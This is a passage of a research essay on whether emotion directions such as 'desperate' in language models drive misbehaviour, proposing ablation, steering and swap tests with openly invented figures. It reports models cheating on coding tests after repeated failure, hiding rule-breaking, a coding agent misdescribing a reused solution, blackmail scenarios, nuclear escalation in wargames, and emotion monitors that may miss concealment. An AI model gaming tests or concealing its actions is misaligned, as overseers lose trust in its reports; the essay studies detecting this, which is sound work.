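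The narrower version of her hypothesis is easier to test. In this version, the model represents constraints, surveillance and irreversibility without rating them as good or bad, and the emotional part of the signal does not affect behaviour. The server test addresses whether the model makes such ratings. The appraisal probes from earlier experiments suggest that models represent some information of this kind when they judge other people's emotions, but don't show that models use it when their own tasks go wrong.

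### Reading both kinds of direction together

Peiris points out that Anthropic used different tools to study different kinds of misbehaviour in Mythos Preview. The table includes activation verbalisers, which are models trained to describe an activation in words. They sometimes invent details.

| Episodes | Emotion directions | Sparse features | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported | Reported |
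| Breaking a rule and hiding it | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Repeated failure, sometimes followed by cheating | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

She proposes making the missing measurements. If features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion scores stayed flat, emotion directions would not capture something important to safety. She also suggests applying both tools to simulated international crises. A study by Kenneth Payne found that three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of such games. A model might escalate without any change in its emotion scores, because stories about such crises usually end in escalation.

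Flat emotion scores would be a good reason not to rely on an emotion monitor to catch concealment. They would be weaker evidence about whether emotion directions contribute to cheating after repeated failure, because these directions may be involved in some kinds of misbehaviour and not others. Peiris's hypothesis also predicts that emotion scores and sparse features will rise together wherever people describe the situation in emotional terms, so a joint rise wouldn't favour the emotional account, although she suggests it would.

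Her proposed timing test has a similar problem. She argues that if features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" direction, or at the same time, desperation is only a correlate of the situation. But appraisal theorists expect a representation of the situation to come first, then the emotion, then the action, so finding that order wouldn't rule out desperation as a cause. The published curves are also too coarse to show the order, since Anthropic averaged the scores over 500 tokens in the episode with the proof and 2,000 in the one with the broken tool.

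Anthropic has already used both tools together, though not on misbehaviour. Researchers asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared the emotion scores with an automated judge's ratings of the emotions it expressed. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.46. Some answers had high scores for negative emotions but sounded untroubled, and in these the researchers found active features for hidden struggles and fake smiles. In one such answer, the features were active where the model was writing about "performing contentment", so they may have reflected the topic rather than suppressed distress. Similarly, in a session about concealment, a feature might simply respond to the word "hide" in the model's reasoning.

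### Later Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) describes monitoring on a much larger scale. For most of the later stages of training, researchers ran probes for emotions and various kinds of misbehaviour on every transcript, then used written descriptions of the activations to investigate the transcripts that stood out.

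A probe for feeling bored unexpectedly flagged a session in which a coding agent found a finished solution in a project's history, used it, and described the result as ordinary engineering. A probe for feeling resigned flagged a long programming session in which the written descriptions mentioned tiredness at the points where the model decided to stop, although the model's own text never did. These cases suggest that emotion probes can help people find sessions worth reading, but they don't show that boredom leads to cheating. With so many transcripts, some of the highest scores will coincide with misbehaviour by chance, and reading only high-scoring sessions can't reveal misbehaviour that the probes miss. A fair test would start with known cases of misbehaviour and similar harmless sessions, and report the emotion scores for all of them.

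The joint test also depends on having the right sparse features. Anthropic looked for signs that the model was thinking about how its training tasks would be graded. The written descriptions contained such signs in many sessions, but the researchers couldn't capture them with sparse features. They suspect that either the features didn't exist or their method of interpreting them was inadequate. A lack of active features is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing a situation.

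The researchers built directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the assistant "will be graded". The same method could produce a direction for having only one attempt left or for taking an action that can't be undone.

Later releases don't seem to have changed the evidence much. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the welfare assessment "contained few surprises", though this is a general remark and not a finding about emotion directions.

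### Changing one and holding the other

To find out whether the situation or the emotion drives the model's behavior, researchers need to change one and hold the other fixed. Let s be a direction for "few options left" and v the "desperate" direction. If the two overlap, subtracting v also lowers the score for s, so a fall in cheating could come from either. Removing s from v, as the earlier test removed tone, leaves a direction v′ at right angles to s. Subtracting v′ lowers the "desperate" score without changing the "few options left" score. If cheating falls, the emotion direction contributes something that this situational feature doesn't explain. Researchers can then subtract the part of s at right angles to v. If only that reduces cheating, Peiris's hypothesis becomes much more plausible. Researchers who choose the wrong situational feature could mistake the effect of the right one for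 an effect of emotion, so it would be sensible to include several, such as the number of attempts left and whether anyone is checking the work.

In the closest existing experiment, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split a "task badness" direction into a mood part and a remainder. The remainder affected cheating, which supports Peiris's suspicion that emotion directions miss something that matters. But the mood part had a larger effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is only a by-product. Because both parts came from a direction for tasks going badly, either could contain an evaluation. Repeating the split with a direction for having few options left, estimated from texts in which nobody minds having few options, would test her claim more directly.

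## Testing for lasting and widespread changes in processing

Steering can show that an emotion direction affects what a model writes and chooses, but Goldenberg and Gross also require an emotion to reorganise how the whole system works for a while. This requirement is separate from their variability objection. When people are frightened, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, and they remember the emotional parts of the event better. Anger makes people readier to confront someone and more sensitive to broken rules. These changes last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood, and they fade as the situation resolves.

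Goldenberg and Gross say that no such lasting, widespread changes in processing happen in Claude. In their view, an emotion direction changes the output as any other feature of the context would, and every pass through the network has the same structure. Zare thinks steering has shown that the directions have effects, but not that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act in a coordinated way.

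The point about fixed structure is weaker than it sounds. Every token does go through the same layers with the same weights. But at each token, the model works out afresh how much attention to give each earlier token. It converts the current activation h into a list called a query, using a table of weights Q, and compares the query with a key, a list it has stored for each earlier token:

score = (Qh) · k

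It then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e^score. Apart from a rescaling step, steering changes the score to:

(Q(h + αv)) · k = (Qh) · k + α(Qv) · k

Suppose a model can attend to only two earlier tokens, one in an error message and one in a style guide. Both have an attention score of 1, so each gets half the attention. If steering toward "afraid" raises the first token's score to 2, its share becomes e² ÷ (e² + e) ≈ 0.73. Attention has narrowed without any change to the model's architecture. This example doesn't show whether real emotion directions have such an effect, but the architecture doesn't rule it out.

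### Local directions and steady behaviour

Anthropic's finding that emotion directions are mostly local gives the objection better support, because local directions don't track Claude's own state over time. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the "desperate" score returned to normal once the model went back to sending ordinary emails. People's emotions usually persist when they change tasks. Someone who is furious about a parking fine can stay furious while writing a cheerful birthday card.

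Anthropic did find one lasting change. The training that turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an assistant raised its scores for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", and lowered its scores for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This general shift lasts too long to be an emotion and is more like a temperament.

An earlier failure may still affect the model even when the score on an emotion direction is low partway through a task. The model can attend to a failed test hundreds of tokens later through the key-value cache and compute again that the task is going badly. The score on the "desperate" direction might be near zero while the model writes a file name, then rise when it chooses its next step. The model's behaviour could therefore be steady for a whole session even though no activation stayed high.

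This is a good answer to the claim that lasting effects need a constantly active state, but it doesn't fully answer Goldenberg and Gross, because everything in the context can persist this way. If a user mentions that her name is Maria, the model can still use the name 5,000 tokens later, and nobody would call that an emotion. For its effect to resemble an emotion's, a failed test would have to change how the model handles unrelated matters, and the change would have to end once the problem was solved.

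Whether the effect ends when its cause does needs a separate test, since cached results don't fade by themselves. A researcher could let a coding task fail several times, then tell the model in half the runs that someone has fixed the problem, and in the other half send an equally long message about something else. If the failures had an emotion-like effect, it should shrink more after the message about the fix. The "desperate" score Anthropic measured fell when the cheat passed the tests, but without this comparison we can't tell whether a lasting state ended or the model just had nothing desperate left to write.

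### Attention, deliberation and unrelated choices

To test for narrowed attention, a researcher can keep the text fixed, steer toward "afraid", and record what share of the model's attention goes to tokens about the threat. If the direction narrows attention, this share should rise more than it does with a random direction or a direction for agitated tone. None of the steering studies discussed so far reports this measurement.

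The closest result comes from Berg and Kaiser's experiments with the two zones. The cache holds a key for each token and also a value, which is the information the model takes from that token. If steering mainly made the model attend more to the passages, most of the effect should have come through the keys. Berg and Kaiser separated the contributions of the keys and values and found no consistent pattern.

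Decision speed is harder to translate to language models. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so time per token is a poor measure of how quickly it decides. Counting the tokens or attempts before the model acts is more useful. Some evidence of this kind already exists: deliberation changed in Claude Mythos Preview, and in the Qwen experiments "task badness" changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes. These effects are stronger evidence than a change in wording because they involve how the model reaches a decision as well as what it decides.

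These results still fall short of what Goldenberg and Gross ask for. The researchers were steering while the model deliberated, so the results don't show that the state would last without steering. Steering might also make the model wordier in general, which a researcher could check by counting tokens on a task that needs no decision, such as explaining how to boil an egg. The researcher should also predict the direction of the change in advance, because both faster and longer deliberation can be explained afterward as reactions to danger. Fear speeds up threat-related decisions in people, but steering toward paranoia made Mythos Preview deliberate more.

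The third thing to measure is whether unrelated choices shift together. In the earlier experiments on arousal, the same steering changed both how often Llama refused harmful requests and how often it agreed with users. A political questionnaire allows a broader test because it covers many separate issues. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues use a German voter-advice tool to study whether steering with emotion directions changes a model's political answers.

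Broad effects alone don't show a reorganisation, although a reorganisation must have them. For example, a direction that made "yes" more likely would change answers on taxes, farming and defence. To test for this, researchers can reverse half the questions, so that agreeing means opposing the policy, and add factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on emotion. They can also check whether the changes have a common source by resetting the emotion score to its usual value. If a single state is responsible, attention, deliberation and choices should all move back toward normal.

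### After the steering stops

While a researcher is steering, any effect could be a direct result of the push. The better test is to steer for a short time, stop, and see what is left. The effect after k tokens is the difference between runs with and without the earlier steering:

effect(k) = average with earlier steering − average without it

If the probability of choosing a cautious option is 0.40 higher than in unsteered runs immediately after the steering stops, 0.20 higher after 100 tokens and 0.10 higher after 200, the effect halves every 100 tokens. The text has to be the same in the steered and unsteered runs, because otherwise the model could be responding to gloomy words it wrote while steered.

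Zare describes a neuroscience experiment in which Vinograd and colleagues stimulated cells in the hypothalamus. Some patterns of stimulation built up and sustained an emotional state, while the effects of other disturbances died away. Zare doesn't take this as evidence that language models have a similar mechanism, but the comparison suggests a test. If "afraid" is a state that the model can sustain, briefly shifting its activations along the "afraid" direction should have a longer-lasting effect than an equally strong shift in a random direction.

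Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and others in which brief steering left emotion-related traces detectable hundreds of tokens later. Traces also last without steering. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a classifier to identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's activations while it replied. In small Qwen and Llama models, the signal decayed over the 400 tokens tested. The signals for anger and fear lasted longest, while those for positive emotions faded soon after an opening remark such as "I am glad to hear that!" But the classifier was identifying the user's emotion, and a long sympathetic reply contains many clues to that emotion.

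Berg and Kaiser's experiments are stronger because they show that steering affects later choices even when the text is held fixed. The effect remained when the steered turns contained only the zone's name and an empty reply. It also grew with the number of steered visits, but for the same total amount of steering, concentrating it in one visit tended to have a larger effect than spreading it over several.

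These results don't show a lasting mood, however, because the choice margin compares the two zones, and a mood that made both more attractive by the same amount wouldn't change it. The effect is closer to a stored opinion of a place. To look for a mood, a researcher would have to stop steering and then offer choices unrelated to either zone.

### Asking the model afterwards

A simpler alternative to these tests is to ask the model whether anything has changed. *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind on Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6. Kalfus first gave each model a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotion, and both agreed with it. Each model then got an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works. While the model processed a prewritten answer, Kalfus added an emotion direction, a control direction or nothing, then asked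 the model whether it had felt anything.

The prewritten answer is a good feature of the design because steering can't change the visible words, so the model can't infer its "emotion" from the answer's tone. Kalfus also ran the test without the argument. In a further version with Qwen, Kalfus replaced the argument with fine-tuning on 1,200 answers that Qwen had written with the argument in view. Kalfus trained a comparison version in the same way, but with an argument that Qwen can't count letters.

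That comparison helps separate the effect of the argument from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The version without fine-tuning has no similar comparison. One group of runs includes 975 words about emotion and the other doesn't, so any difference could come from having the topic in the context. An equally long argument about counting letters would have been a better control here too. Each model also agreed in a single reply, which Kalfus reused throughout, and agreeing once with a long argument is weak evidence that the model was convinced. Kalfus calls the results preliminary and says they are not evidence for or against consciousness.

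A larger study shows that little can be concluded from the answers in such experiments. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the "pain" direction from the earlier button experiments while models did neutral tasks, then stopped steering and asked them what had changed. In a control condition, the models reread the same answers without steering. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name the pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. The smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost never named it, and the best result was 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 in the control.

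An effect was still detectable in the models' activations. At the last token before the report, a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when the models had only reread the text. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. The effect wasn't unique to emotions, since the classifier could also detect when Ferrara had added a random direction.

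Ferrara also trained the models to report the state. After fine-tuning on examples with identical text, the models named the added emotion correctly on every new task when the wording matched that used in training. They mostly failed with directions that weren't in the training set, often reporting that nothing had happened. The training taught them to name particular states but didn't give them a general ability to examine themselves.

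Reports of pain are also hard to trust. In another condition, Ferrara kept the steering on during both the question and the answer. As a control, the steered models judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. An unsteered model also read the answers the steered models had written to the neutral tasks. The table gives the share of trials in which each found pain, with a steering vector 1.5 times as long as a typical activation. The adapters are small additions trained to stop the models from denying that they have feelings.

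| Model | Steered model, about itself | Steered model, about a neutral passage | Unsteered model, reading the steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of trials, but this is weak evidence that it was reporting its own state, because it found pain almost exactly as often in someone else's neutral passage. Steering had affected everything it wrote. With weaker steering, close to the strength used in the original pain experiments, the models could still answer the question properly, and they named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

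The results for fear were sometimes different. Under the stronger push, Qwen2.5-7B reported fear in itself in 37.2 per cent of trials but in the neutral passage in only 7.5 per cent. This is better evidence that the report concerned the model's own state, although a question about oneself may simply prompt more emotional language than a question about a passage.

Larger models may be better at this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that some of the company's models could occasionally detect and name a concept that researchers had added to their activations. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews the following year's work and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models, with results Shiller calls "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, but notes that outside researchers can't directly test the models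 most likely to introspect, which belong to the leading companies.

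## A complete test of one direction, with worked numbers

None of the studies described so far runs all of these tests on a single emotion direction. The example below applies them all to a "desperate" direction in a fictional model. Its scores and cheating rates are invented, and figures from real experiments are given with the study's name.

### The design

The researcher writes a set of coding tasks, each with a history in which the model has already failed three times. In the solvable version, the failed test points to a bug that the model can fix. In the blocked version, two tests contradict each other, so the model can't pass both without cheating. The two versions differ only in one expected value in one test, so they match almost token for token. Each version comes with either composed notes ("Third attempt failed. Rereading the tests.") or agitated ones ("It failed AGAIN! Why won't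 this WORK?").

The researcher settles on a layer in advance and measures the "desperate" score at the tokens of the third test report. Here are the invented averages:

| | Composed | Agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4 | 5 |
| Solvable | 1 | 2 |

situation: (4 + 5) ÷ 2 − (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3

wording: (5 + 2) ÷ 2 − (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

interaction: (5 − 4) − (2 − 1) = 0

The score depends mostly on the situation. Agitated notes add one point whether or not the task is blocked, so the interaction is zero.

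Another useful check is whether the score responds to failure rather than to numbers in general. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues checked this for "task badness" with a message that gave the number of failed attempts and the number of seconds the tests took. The score rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. It showed no comparable rise with the number of seconds.

Even a score that passes these checks may be a poor predictor of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems with a forbidden shortcut, task badness was higher in runs that cheated than in runs that solved the problem honestly, but it was just as high in runs that failed honestly. To find out whether the score affects cheating, the researcher has to change it and see whether the model cheats more or less often.

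### Removing the direction

The interventions use only the composed version, so agitated notes can't explain the results. The researcher removes a direction at the tokens of the third test report, then lets the model continue by itself. The invented cheating rates are:

| Direction removed | Blocked | Solvable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| "Desperate" | 25% | 10% |
| Tone | 38% | Not tested |
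| Random | 39% | Not tested |

With no direction removed, the model cheats 30 percentage points more often on blocked tasks than on solvable ones. Removing the "desperate" direction halves that difference to 15 points. It also lowers cheating on blocked tasks by 14 points more than removing a random direction does.

Estimating these figures precisely takes many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for "half of the difference" would be about 16 to 84 per cent. With 400, it would still be 33 to 67 per cent.

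The tone result is weaker than it looks, because composed text has little agitation to remove. A fairer control would repeat the removals with agitated notes and change the activations by the same amount in each removal.

The unchanged 10 per cent on solvable tasks suggests that removing the direction hasn't made the model generally worse at coding, but the model could still have stopped recognising failure, as Qwen did under strong steering. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness at a strength of 0.25, 99 per cent of replies to a rejection in the honest runs pointed out that the tests were contradictory. This fell to 54 per cent at 0.375 and 10 per cent at 0.5. The researcher should therefore count how many replies on the blocked tasks point out the contradiction.

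### From half the difference to a share

To claim that the "desperate" direction carries half of the effect of being blocked, we would need to meet the requirements of causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied these methods to gender bias in language models, explains the idea with a drug that affects patients directly and also leads them to take aspirin. The aspirin is the mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is the indirect effect. In the coding test, the blocked task corresponds to the drug and the "desperate" score to the aspirin.

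A simple way to calculate the mediator's share of the effect is to hold the mediator fixed and subtract the effect that remains from the total, which here gives 30 − 15 = 15 points. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, this works only if the cause and the mediator don't interact, and if nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, patients who take aspirin may differ from other patients in ways that affect their recovery. In a language model, the researcher can avoid this problem by setting the score directly. But removing the direction also removes anything else that lies along it, such as a signal for having few options left, so the direction's share of the effect may be larger than desperation's share.

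The size of the change matters too. Removal sets the score to 0, but the solvable runs average 1. The researcher should use the earlier formula to set the score to 1 to find out what the model would do on a blocked task if it were only as "desperate" as on a solvable one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this point by placing every intervention on a scale defined by two matched runs. On that scale, removal goes a third too far, because it lowers the score by 4 when the difference between the runs is 3. If each unit had the same effect, setting the score to 1 would reduce cheating by only about 11 points, to about 29 per cent. Suppose the researcher tries it and the rate is still 25 per cent.

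Ahmad and colleagues calculated such a share for real models that were judging statements true or false. They replaced the values of one or two neurons with the values from a matched statement of the opposite kind. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the preference for the correct answer, summed over true and false statements, from 7.78 to 3.67:

(7.78 − 3.67) ÷ 7.78 ≈ 0.53

In the other three models, the share was between 54 and 57 per cent.

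A share also depends on the scale. Half of the difference in percentage points isn't half of the difference in odds. A cheating rate of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, 25 per cent means 1 to 3, and 40 per cent means 2 to 3. Being blocked therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by six, and removing "desperate" halves them. On a logarithmic scale, the share is:

log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.39

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logarithmic scale. The parts of a model add to the scores of possible next tokens, and the same addition can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. This favors log-odds when the model chooses between two letters. A full coding run involves thousands of tokens, so neither scale is clearly right and the researcher should report both.

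### When the model compensates

Removing a direction can also understate its contribution, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in the later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

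Ahmad and colleagues think much of this apparent repair occurs because some components always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, so they counteract it less when a researcher weakens it. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 behaved this way. If "desperate" has such components, the 15 points are the effect that remains after their counteraction has weakened, and the direction's own effect on cheating is larger. The coding model could also process the test report again at a later token and recompute that it is stuck.

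If two directions are each enough to produce cheating, removing either one alone changes nothing, which hides its contribution. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks and that experiments on one component at a time systematically miss it. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore try removing "desperate" together with other directions that also distinguish blocked from solvable tasks.

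### The swap test

The swap test approaches the question from the other side. Instead of removing "desperate" from a blocked run, the researcher copies it from a blocked run into a solvable one. This is a form of activation patching, which means replacing part of a model's activations in one run with the values from another. Let h(s) be an activation from the solvable run and h(b) the one at the same token of the matched blocked run. The formula for setting a score applies again, with the blocked run's score as the target:

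h(s) + (h(b) · v − h(s) · v)v

Using the earlier direction v = (0.6, 0.8), suppose h(s) = (3, −1), which scores 1, and h(b) = (4, 2), which scores 4. The swap gives:

(3, −1) + (4 − 1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 1.4)

This scores 4, as in the blocked run. Everything at right angles to v still comes from the solvable run.

Suppose that the swap raises cheating on solvable tasks from 10 to 18 per cent. Together with the earlier result for blocked tasks, this completes a table of invented cheating rates:

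| | "Desperate" score of 1 | "Desperate" score of 4 | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Solvable | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Effect of the task | 15 points | 22 points | |

The higher score adds 15 points to cheating on blocked tasks but only 8 on solvable ones. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two interventions measure different quantities. Inserting a component into the other run measures its effect alone. Overwriting it in the original run measures that effect plus its interaction with everything else that differs between the runs. The total therefore has three parts:

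30 = 8 (score alone) + 15 (task alone) + 7 (both together)

The direction's share is 27 per cent (8 ÷ 30) if none of the last 7 points are attributed to it, and 50 per cent if all of them are. The interaction almost disappears on the log-odds scale, because the swap roughly doubles the odds of cheating and the reverse change halves them. In this example, the difference between 8 and 15 points comes mostly from measuring in percentage points.

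In real models, the two interventions can disagree much more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then says that John handed something over. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. When they inserted one attention head's output into a run on a sentence with no repeated name, the preference for the correct name rose by 2.58. Overwriting the same head in the ordinary run lowered it by only 0.29. The effects of removing heads also didn't add up. Overwriting all 144 heads had a smaller effect (3.68) than overwriting only the 26 that other researchers had identified as responsible for the task (4.75). The shares of several emotion directions therefore needn't add up to 100 per cent.

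Using similar texts reduces the problem. When the two sentences differed by only one word, the two interventions produced almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar sentences, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in larger versions of GPT-2. This is why the blocked and solvable tasks should differ by a single expected value.

Each intervention can also miss an effect that the other detects. Suppose the model cheats only when "desperate" is active and the task has no honest solution. Removing "desperate" would then stop the cheating, but inserting it into a solvable run would do nothing. If either condition were enough, inserting "desperate" into a solvable run would produce cheating, but removing it from a run with no honest solution would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates.

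A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that "desperate" has no influence, especially if the solvable tasks are so easy that cheating is pointless. Difficult but solvable problems with a tempting shortcut would make a better test. The problems in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments had honest solutions and a forbidden shortcut, which was a function that returned the answer.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

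A swap can produce the expected behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Normally only the third number affects the output, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

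Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which has nothing to do with the third number. With an input of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Copying the part along v from the second into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes:

(0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5

The swap changed the output from 1 to 5 by using a difference in the first number, which has no effect, to turn on the second, which is normally inactive. The output would have changed the same way if v carried the input.

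Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Swapping one direction inside a layer reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping all of the layer's internal values increased it by 8 per cent. They think this problem is less likely when swapping the activations that pass between layers, where emotion directions are.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider the evidence from real models weak. The swap that moved the preference by 46.7 per cent changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They also applied Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions to the tiny network's third number. The test deletes the part of a direction that the next step ignores. Everyone agrees that the third number produces the network's output,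 yet it lost 80 per cent of its effect. The test can reject a correct explanation, so a researcher studying "desperate" shouldn't rely on it alone.

A simpler check is to compare the effect of swapping the direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose copying the whole activation at the third test report raises cheating on solvable tasks from 10 to 26 per cent. The 8 points from "desperate" are then a plausible part of that 16-point rise. If copying the whole activation added only 2 points, the rest of it would have to be cancelling most of the direction's effect, and 8 points would be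 a poor estimate of what being blocked normally does at those tokens.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses mainly when researchers had trained a direction to have the largest possible effect. A direction computed by averaging over stories isn't trained this way. But picking the layer or emotion word that changes cheating most also selects for a large effect, so the researcher should then measure the effect again on new tasks.

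Researchers can't reliably detect a misleading swap from how unusual the new activation looks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods, including swaps along a simple difference of averages, produce activations outside the model's normal range. They point out that this can be harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part.

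Liu and Chen (2026) tested this kind of detection in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test set, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which swaps depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the nearest normal activation identified these swaps less well than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

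Liu and Chen got better results by forcing each neuron later in the model back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the swap's effect disappeared. This identified the misleading swaps with AUROCs of at least 0.82 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

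In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, less than 1 per cent of successful swaps seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30 per cent for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test the researchers had deliberately kept their search away from the directions that normally carry the information. A researcher could repeat the "desperate" swap while keeping later neurons within the ranges found in ordinary blocked runs that ended in cheating. If cheating on solvable tasks stays near 18 per cent, the swap is less likely to be working through an unnatural route.

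### What each pattern of results supports

The invented results fit the first row of the table below. The score follows the situation, raising or lowering it changes the cheating rate, and removing tone or a random direction has very little effect. These results support the appraisal and driver readings together, but Peiris could still argue that the direction represents only having few options left, and not that this is bad. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the model still recognises failed tests.

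| Pattern of results | Reading it supports | Rivals that survive | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score follows the situation; removal lowers cheating and insertion raises it; tone and random directions do little | Appraisal and driver | The direction stands for a feature of the situation, with no evaluation; the swap uses an unnatural route | Keep the events the same and change the goal; subtract "desperate" while holding "few options left" fixed |
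| Score follows the situation; removal lowers cheating, but insertion does nothing | Driver, but only when the model is blocked; appraisal remains possible | Removal deleted something else; the solvable tasks gave no reason to cheat | Insert the direction on hard, solvable tasks with a tempting shortcut |
| Score follows the situation; insertion raises cheating, but removal does nothing | The direction can drive cheating, but the model may not depend on it | Another direction does the same job; the swap uses an unnatural route | Remove several related directions together; compare with a whole-activation swap |
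| Score follows the situation; neither intervention changes cheating | Appraisal without driver | The score tracks the situation without evaluating it; compensation hides an effect | Change the goal; remove the direction at every layer |
| Score follows the wording; removing tone lowers cheating as much as removing "desperate" | Style, with tone affecting the choice | The tone direction also contains some desperation | Check that the tone direction doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones; steer at the final layer |
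| Score follows the wording; neither intervention changes cheating | Style only | The stories or the layer were a poor choice | Estimate the direction again from composed stories |
| A random direction changes cheating as much as "desperate" does | None | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect | Use weaker interventions and more random directions |
| Removal lowers cheating, but the model reports failed tests as passed | None | The model no longer recognises failure | Set the score to its value in solvable runs instead of removing the direction |
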